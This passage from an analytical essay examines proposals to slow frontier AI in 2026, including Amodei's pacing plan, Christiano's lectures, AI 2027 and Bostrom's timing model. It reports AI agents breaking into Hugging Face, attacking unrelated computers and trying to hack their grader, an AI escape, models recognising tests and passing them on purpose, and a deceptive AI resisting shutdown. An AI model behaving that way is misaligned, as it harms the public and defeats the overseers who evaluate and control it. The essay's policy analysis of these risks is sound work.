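Anthropic now has public shareholders too. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. The shares had already fallen below their $83 offer price the week before the announcement, UNN reports. Managers find it harder to extend a delay when recent investors are already losing money.

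Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. The November delay supports Amodei's claim, because no incident forced him to choose it. We still don't know how much Anthropic would give up, because it has not yet had to stay paused while a rival took a clear lead.

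### How competition entered the companies' rules

Both companies had accounted for competition in their safety policies before the pauses. In 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework saying that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed, and it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

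In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

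The reasoning makes sense for a single company. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that holds back its own does little to protect the public and ends up with less money and influence. But if every company follows the same reasoning, they will all be only as careful as the least careful one. A promise to pause only with a significant lead also has little effect when the leading companies are a few months apart, because most of them will lack such a lead most of the time.

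The companies' written rules poorly predicted what they did in 2026. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model. OpenAI's policy allowed it to loosen its safeguards in response to competitors, but it tightened them. In August, it was also rewriting that policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Because the rules are voluntary, a company's leaders can choose to be more or less cautious than the rules require, and their choice can change from month to month.

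### From weeks to years

The pauses showed that a frontier company can stop its riskiest training within days while its customers barely notice, but they had only a small direct effect on how long people will stay in charge. If AI becomes able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, as the fast forecasts suggest, a six-week pause at one company would delay when that company has such AI by about six weeks at most, and by less if its smaller experiments continue. It might not delay when the world first has such AI, because another company could build it first.

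The benefit could still last longer than the pause. Better security makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing a model's weights, which protects the lead that a longer pause would depend on. Monitoring systems also remain in place once training resumes. But the fixes become less effective as models improve, and the security work done in August did not prevent the escape in September.

A longer pause would need a different kind of exit condition. Engineers can list the weaknesses in a computer network, fix them and attack the network again to test the fixes, but nobody has a comparable list for alignment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on a shared capability limit and not exceed it until they can monitor their models better. He suggests requiring, for example, an alternative to reading a model's written reasoning before developers exceed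 the limit. Exame notes that even the limit would be hard to define, because one of his proposed measures depends on the data each company uses, and training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its score.

Other companies would also need proof that a long pause was real. In 2026, the companies mostly decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume, and rivals had little reason to check, because a two-week pause gave the rivals an advantage. If several companies stopped for a year, each would worry that another was still training in secret, and an announcement three weeks after the fact would not reassure them.

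Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So even if every American company paused together, they would lose that lead before the pause had lasted as long as Lifland thinks necessary, unless China slowed down too.

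## A slowdown of one or two years

A pause of a few weeks at one company gives alignment researchers very little time. Amodei, Christiano and several others recommend slowing down every leading company, mostly without stopping any of them, to gain months or years. How much time this would gain depends on who slows down and whether anyone else catches up.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic postponed its next model.

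His two reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

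Under his plan, companies would keep training new models but take longer to make each one safe. It has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety rules, report incidents and examine models during training as well as afterwards. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way.
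2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Antitrust law restricts such agreements between competitors, so the companies would need a waiver from the government.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In between is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's model for it is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles.

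Amodei thinks the most effective way to slow companies down is a law that covers every leading US developer, including the unwilling ones. But passing a law takes time, so he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. In 2023, he saw little use for extra time, because models then couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. The Indian Express reports that he would use the time for alignment, testing, more careful operations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

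If critical capability is a year away at the present pace, companies would have to work at half speed to gain one extra year, and at a third of the speed to gain two. At Anthropic, half speed would mean roughly the pace of 2024 and 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. Daily life would hardly change, because people would still get better AI tools, though less often. Amodei expects progress to still seem fast.

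A delay of two years would be longer than the American lead over China, unless that lead grew or China slowed down too. Amodei therefore also wants to slow China through limits on its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both if the restrictions slowed China more than the plan slowed American companies, but nobody has shown that they would.

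### How far the plan had got by the end of November

The first step had progressed furthest. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. But Zvi says the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they were promised, because employee-level access would also let them see trade secrets.

For the second step, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. States could pass stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Zvi supports most of this but doubts that the first three elements would have much effect. He thinks a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements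 but gave regulators little information.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it, because the answer would show how much of his case depends on China. A treaty that everyone kept would remove his worry about authoritarian states, but his other two arguments would still apply.

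### Why Christiano would slow down early

Amodei mainly wants time to make models safer, while Christiano also wants time to make a later stop possible. Christiano set out his recommendations in November in the last of his three Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. The recommendations range from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination, according to the lectures' introduction. He would slow development now and pause research on frontier algorithms until companies have better security and both companies and governments are better at assessing risk and acting on it.

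Suppose a company skips this preparation and automates its research. Some months later, it has a model that it can't reliably control, and it decides not to release it. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that the model or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. Zvi adds that the company would then be in a close race with a thief who is even less able to handle the model safely, and could no longer risk stopping. He thinks a company has at least some chance of protecting a model from a hostile state if it keeps the model for internal use, but none once the model runs on chips across the big cloud services.

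Better security won't help if nobody notices that a model has become dangerous. Models like Astra can often recognise a test, so a company that relied on testing might miss the danger and carry on well past the point where it had meant to stop.

Governments would also need to be able to enforce a stop. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI system resisting human control could recruit allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or the government or a technology company was abusing AI. If people didn't believe the government, it would struggle to enforce the shutdown. It would be much easier to set up the institutions needed to enforce a stop, and explain them to the public, before any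 AI system could interfere.

Christiano's argument also counts against a milder proposal from Elon Musk. Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thinks research itself is unlikely to slow. He suggests companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but companies could still use their unreleased models to build stronger ones, and they would hold more and more files worth stealing.

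The drawback of an early slowdown is that researchers have only weaker models to study. This hardly affects security work, since engineers can protect a company's servers without a better model. It matters more for alignment research, although Amodei has called today's models an "almost endless gold mine", which suggests there is already plenty to study.

### The late slowdown in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes what might happen if a company slowed down very late. By autumn 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI system that does the company's research better than any human. Evidence emerges that the system is working against the company, and the story then splits into two endings.

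In the race ending, a small committee of company leaders and government officials lets the work continue because China is only months behind. AI systems eventually take over and kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the suspect system, brings in outside alignment researchers and confirms that the system has been deceptive. OpenBrain shuts it down, goes back to older models and then builds new ones that reason in English, so that people can read their reasoning.

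The US government keeps OpenBrain in the lead despite this delay by using emergency powers to take computing power from rival American companies and give it to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from about 20% to 50%. By spring 2028, a few months later than in the race ending, OpenBrain has a superintelligence that follows instructions.

A few months are enough in the story because researchers catch the AI system in time, it doesn't escape, and they find a training method that works almost at once. Christiano's worries about theft and missed warnings apply to each of these steps. The scenario's creators acknowledged that the ending made optimistic technical assumptions, and said they did not endorse many of the actions in it.

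In the slowdown ending, humans stay in control, but only the few people on the committee hold power. They command the world's most powerful technology, and the public depends on them to use it well. A successful slowdown could therefore extend human control and still leave most people with little say.

### What restraint buys, and what it costs

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that to develop advanced AI safely, people have to learn how to make each new level of capability safe, measure how dangerous the next step is, and hold back when it is too dangerous. Christiano's case for slowing down now is largely that companies and governments are still bad at the last two.

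Suppose researchers need 18 months to learn how to control the next generation of AI, and companies will build it in 12. Unless something delays them, the companies will have dangerous AI for six months. AI systems could shorten the 18 months by doing much of the safety work, but they could also shorten the 12 months. Carlsmith thinks time would matter even if AI did all the alignment research. He also thinks critics who consider such a scenario realistic but reject restraint are in effect planning to die in it.

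He considers the case for having the option to slow down quite strong, and calls this "building the brakes". But he sees several ways in which using them could do harm:

- People would wait longer for the benefits of safe superintelligence, and some would die waiting. Amodei mentions that his own father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure.
- International schemes could concentrate power by moving AI development into a few projects.
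- Democracies might give up ground to authoritarian states.
- A badly designed slowdown could anger or divide the public without making anyone safer.
- Progress could build up behind the restrictions and then reach a society that has had no time to adapt to it.

The risks to democracy and to the balance of power depend on who restrains whom. A company that restrains itself gives no one new authority, but it loses ground to every competitor. A government that restrains all the companies in its territory keeps them from losing ground to each other, which is one reason to prefer a law to voluntary pauses. They can still lose ground to foreign companies.

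If the leading countries restrain one another, none has to fall behind. But someone must then decide which research may continue and when a more powerful model is safe enough to build. Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power in schemes that involve these decisions, although he thinks a good scheme probably should involve them.

*AI 2027* describes another arrangement, in which a government restrains every company except one. The United States keeps its lead over China, and that company and its overseers gain enormous power. Amodei's plan is meant to avoid this by applying the same limits to all the leading companies.

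The other harms of a slowdown affect people no matter who imposes it. A patient who needs a new drug loses a year of research whether the slowdown comes from a treaty or a national law. Alignment failures could kill far more people than a short delay would, so this harm is easier to justify for one or two years than for decades, especially if existing models can speed up medicine in the meantime.

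### The pressure to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees from every leading US AI company signed an open letter about automated AI research. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that the industry might have to slow down.

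The letter calls for the ability to slow down, which is a smaller demand than an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, say its argument holds only if companies are close to fully automating AI research, this automation is seriously dangerous, and the option to slow down is a good response. They consider all three uncertain, so they want the government to start with measures that would cost little if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

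The public seems to agree with the signatories. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans said the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

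Neither result shows that people would support a particular slowdown. Gallup asked about safety rules together with data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. It also didn't mention China or delays to medical research, and people might have answered differently if it had. In the podcast discussion *ModelTalk* (Schneider, Lambert and Sun), the writer Jasmine Sun describes how anger about data centres merged with fear of uncontrolled AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by blocking a local data centre, which would do little to slow the leading companies.

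Some critics of AI companies oppose letting them design the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his plan. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that rules would protect established companies because newcomers couldn't afford to comply. It also questions the independence of the evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

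These are good reasons for a government, rather than the companies, to choose the evaluators and set the limits. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The same reasons are weaker grounds for rejecting a slowdown, because a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer.

### Trump's position

President Trump has opposed a slowdown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his argument that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States must keep its lead over China. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, Trump had also called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper responds with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit,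 which is close to The American Conservative's complaint.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic's Dario Amodei sees it as supporting steps similar to embedded evaluators.

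None of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models, so the accord is consistent with Trump's promise around the same time never to "stifle" AI. It could still make a later slowdown easier, since an auditor already working inside a company could check whether it was obeying a limit.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down, even with little time to set up the rules, although preparation would make a slowdown more effective and reduce its downsides. A commenter replied that no existing law gives the government this power and that Congress would take too long to pass one. If the commenter is right, a slowdown on Amodei's timetable depends mostly on voluntary action by the companies for now.

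### China and the fear of falling behind

After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his November essay. The channel could help one government warn the other about an escaped AI system, but it doesn't commit either government to slower development.

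*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, preserve American dominance and exclude China from setting the rules. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei openly wants to restrict China's access to chips and keep the United States ahead. Chinese leaders have little reason to accept a joint limit if they think its purpose is to keep them behind the United States.

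Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled this problem as a race between a leader and a follower. According to The New Indian Express, the result depends on the size of the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure the two sides are that there is a prize. Under some conditions, both pause or both race. Under others, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In another case, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it.

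The newspaper thinks Amodei's plan assumes this last case. In the model, the follower stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, but taking away its chips doesn't make it stop. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information with China about incidents. Export controls could still keep China behind while it raced, which would protect the time American companies gained. But evidence of danger, such as a full account of the Hugging Face attack, might do more to persuade Chinese leaders to slow down too.

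The size of the prize also matters. In the model, the more the winner of the race stands to gain, the fewer agreements are worth making for either side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the stakes are very high when he said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

Even two willing governments would find it hard to agree on how fast AI should advance. In *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, but *The New Indian Express* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because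 they couldn't detect them from a distance. A similar AI agreement might limit the size of data centres but not the research done inside them.

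## A brief pause just before superintelligence: Bostrom's timing model

Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about extinction, has made a case for moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pausing briefly to make it safe. Amodei and Christiano would slow AI down earlier, while it is still well short of superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would be best for people alive now.

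Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, where a player can be safe by putting the gun down. A patient with advanced heart disease is in danger without the operation, but may still want to wait for a more skilful surgeon. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

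Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he would not argue this perspective is the correct one, and that it may be one component of a fuller view. The paper also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His advice therefore applies only to someone who cares about the length and quality of existing people's lives and accepts his assumptions.

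### Launching compared with never launching

Suppose a launch has a probability p of killing everyone at once. The average person has L₀ years left without superintelligence and L₁ years left if a launch succeeds. Launching then gives an expected (1 − p) × L₁ years, and never launching gives L₀. Launching gives more when

p < 1 − L₀ / L₁

Bostrom sets L₀, the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For L₁, the remaining life expectancy if superintelligence is launched and people survive, he assumes that new medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

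The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good. The result also assumes that everyone would get the treatment, which one commenter on LessWrong doubted. If one person in ten lived 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the cutoff 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking death without gaining any extra years.

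Bostrom told another commenter that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The calculation only compares life expectancies, and he accepts that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately.

### When to stop waiting

The choice is usually about how long to wait before launching superintelligence. If safety research lowers the risk each year, a later launch is safer, but people die in the meantime.

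Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5% in the model, and m₁ the chance afterwards, about 0.07%. Let r be the rate at which safety research reduces the catastrophe risk p. Waiting a year lowers p by about r × p, and each percentage point is worth 14 years of life expectancy, which is 1% of 1,400. People also live through one more ordinary year. The cost is that a fraction m₀ of them die before the launch, and each loses a (1 − p) chance of 1,400 years. So it is worth waiting as long as

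r × p × 1,400 + 1 > m₀ × (1 − p) × 1,400

The two sides are equal, and it is time to launch, when p has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom reaches the same answer by writing a formula for total expected life at each launch date and finding its maximum. If the risk starts at p₀, the wait is ln(p₀/p*)/r years.

For example, suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. At first, a year of waiting gains about 30 years of life expectancy and loses 28, so it makes sense to wait. The gain and loss become equal when the risk falls to 18.6%, after about eight months.

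The launch threshold p* depends on how fast research reduces the risk, but not on the starting risk. The table gives the threshold for four rates of progress, followed by Bostrom's waiting times for several starting risks.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
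| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow progress can favour an early launch. The system soon becomes safe when progress is fast. If progress is slow, waiting hardly helps, so the model favours launching despite an even chance that the system kills everyone.

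### What a year of delay costs in lives

At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means about 62 million deaths, assuming that superintelligence would have prevented all of them immediately. That assumption overstates the toll of delay, because even an excellent drug takes time to test, manufacture and deliver. With about 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. In a simple count, a year's delay saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers that risk by about three quarters of a percentage point.

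Bostrom's model requires a much larger reduction: at a risk of 20%, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about two percentage points. The main reason is that the model assumes 2.5% of people die every year, while the actual 62 million deaths a year are only about 0.8% of the world's population. The 2.5% rate reflects the roughly 40 years the average person has left, but the model applies it every year, even though most of these deaths will come decades from now. Using a death rate of 0.8% in the same formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about eleven years, or slightly less because today's population will grow older.

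In his basic model, Bostrom's conclusion that the best delay is usually short depends heavily on this simplification. He advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers, but this conclusion is itself about numbers.

### How values change the answer

Bostrom then adds further assumptions one after another. The next table follows three cases through the successive versions.

| Version of the model | Risk 20%, falling by 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling by 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling by 1% a year |
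|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Each extra year also adds less to a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting lengthens all three waits because most of the benefit of a launch is centuries away. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The cutoff for launching instead of never launching drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure applies only if people care as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year.

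A better quality of life after the launch shortens the wait, since each year of waiting is a year of worse life. It can also reverse the effect of discounting. When life before and after the launch is equally good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% lengthens the wait in the middle column from 10.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 6.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Even if life after the launch is ten times as good, the wait is still 4.1 years, since people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

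The last row reflects people's reluctance to gamble with the life they already have. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from research in health economics. This reluctance makes him only slightly more cautious. When the waits in that row end, the chance of killing everyone is still 18%, 21% and 48%.

Averages also hide conflicts between people's interests. An 80-year-old with cancer may die during a delay that a healthy 20-year-old will easily survive, and somebody whose life is miserable has less to lose if the launch goes wrong. People in poor countries are younger on average but still have fewer years left than people in rich ones. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would therefore favour an earlier launch, though he gives no figures for the size of this effect.

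The main exception is the view that around seventy years make a full life and later ones add little. On this view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks old age now seems to have little value largely because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

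### Why go fast and then pause

Bostrom's most elaborate model, the source of his main recommendation, drops the assumption that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once a developer has built AGI, researchers can test it in a closed environment, adjust it and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems.

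He models the burst as a fall in risk of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, and 25% a year for the next year. After that, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then by 2% a year. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months. At 5% a year, the rate he assumes before AGI in some scenarios, the same reduction would take more than 12 years.

Suppose AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts nine months. It lasts 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50%, and 2.2 years if it starts at 80%. In the 50% case, five years of research and the pause bring the risk down to about 20% before launch.

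The pause would apply to full scale-up and general release. Researchers would keep working on the finished system, and everyone else would keep using existing AI. People would stay in charge for a few more months or years, in a world that might be more dangerous than today's. Bostrom says systems just short of AGI could bring new bioweapons, swarms of drones and a greater risk of war. If the death rate doubled, the best pauses would be a little shorter.

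In the model, time before AGI is worth less than time just after it. If developers could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they should often hurry. Suppose AGI would normally take 20 years, the risk starts at 20% and research reduces it by 5% a year. The best plan is to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doubts that anyone can change the time to AGI much, since it depends on technical difficulty and competition. The pause is therefore the more practical half of his advice.

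The length of the best pause comes almost directly from the timetable Bostrom assumes. He publishes results for 56 combinations of scenario and starting risk, and a pause is worthwhile in 44 of them. In 32 of those, the best pause ends exactly when one of his periods of faster research ends, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. If the period of faster research lasted three years instead, many of the best pauses would probably last about three years too.

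The death rate matters less here than in the basic model, because discounting also creates impatience. Bostrom tests what would happen if the death rate dropped to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI became available. In the five-year example, the best pause grows from nine months to 1.3 years at a starting risk of 20%, and from 1.3 to 6.3 years at 50%. At a lower discount rate and a starting risk of 80%, it grows to 22 years.

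One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical advance is without superintelligence, even though the advance would greatly change his answer. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts this as another reason to pause late, when better AI is available to help with medicine.

Developers could use safety tests, rather than a fixed date, to decide when to launch. In Bostrom's version, researchers run a new test each time they reduce the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails 30% of the time. The launch comes sooner after repeated passes and later after failures. In the five-year scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. This assumes that a dangerous system can't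 recognise a test and pass it on purpose. Astra could often recognise tests.

### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Badly written rules could slow useful products without reducing the real dangers. A national security exemption could push AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight. Research could also move to countries that care less about safety, and chips could pile up, making progress more sudden once the pause ends.

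A pause could also do harm by working too well. An authority strong enough to enforce it might become oppressive, and a temporary ban might never end. Bostrom suggests one way a ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. The people who decide are usually neither very old nor very sick, so waiting a few more decades suits them. When those decades are over, a new group with the same reasons to wait may have replaced them.

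Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Government bans and international agreements could last longer, but they carry more of the risks above. One commenter argued that many items on Bostrom's list describe a failed pause, so they are not reasons to avoid a successful one. This is fair, but a government has to choose a policy before it knows whether the pause will succeed.

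### Future generations and human control

The new paper gives no weight to the people who would never be born if a failed launch killed everyone, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make that loss central to the debate about extinction. The commenter habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on the distant future, so he thinks concern for existing people describes governments' behaviour better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live.

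Giving future generations some weight, even if not equal weight, can change the result. Another commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years, and life expectancy dropped from 1,120 to 1,008 years. Launching immediately was no longer the best choice in any case in Bostrom's table.

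*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* denies that the possibility of extinction makes AI so different from housing, medicine or war that people need another framework to judge it. On LessWrong, a commenter with a similar view argued that if every possible future person counts, the billions alive today barely matter. This is a reasonable objection to giving future people full weight, but it doesn't justify the short delays, because a sacrifice of 10% for future people gives them far less than full weight.

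The model also counts only how long and how well people live. By that measure, a launch would be a complete success if a benevolent AI system took all authority from humans and kept them healthy for 1,400 years. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher than 97%, since such a system might not kill everybody. Human control therefore matters in the model only if it keeps people alive or improves their lives. Jan Kulveit, one of the first to reply on LessWrong, pointed out that people want other things too, including a world they understand. Another commenter noted that some outcomes are worse than death, such as a few powerful people using an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. Launching could then leave people worse off than never launching, even if nobody died.

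### Consent to the risk

A heart patient can refuse an operation, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including those who refused. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Haggstrom considers it excessive to require everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He doubts they would, because he thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

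Bostrom's replies to Kulveit partly address this. He says an analysis can inform the decision no matter who makes it, and that the real process is unlikely to be fully legitimate anyway. This justifies doing the calculation, but not letting one company or government act on it for everyone else, especially as the paper shows that the old and the young, or the sick and the healthy, should want different dates.

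### Would safety research speed up in time?

The case for a late pause depends on the burst of safety progress, and Bostrom offers reasons to expect it but no measurements. Amodei's view that researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023 gives the idea some support. But it also suggests that they can already learn a lot without AGI, which weakens the reason to rush towards it.

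The company pauses of 2026 are less encouraging. Engineers fixed security flaws within weeks, but nobody reported a comparable advance in alignment, which Lifland expects to take many years.

Without the burst, if safety progress stays at 5% a year, the basic version of Bostrom's model favours launching immediately, rather than pausing for longer, whenever the risk is below about 32%. The model often favours launching even when safety research is slow and the danger is high, because waiting then brings so little benefit. People who hold those two beliefs usually want to wait.

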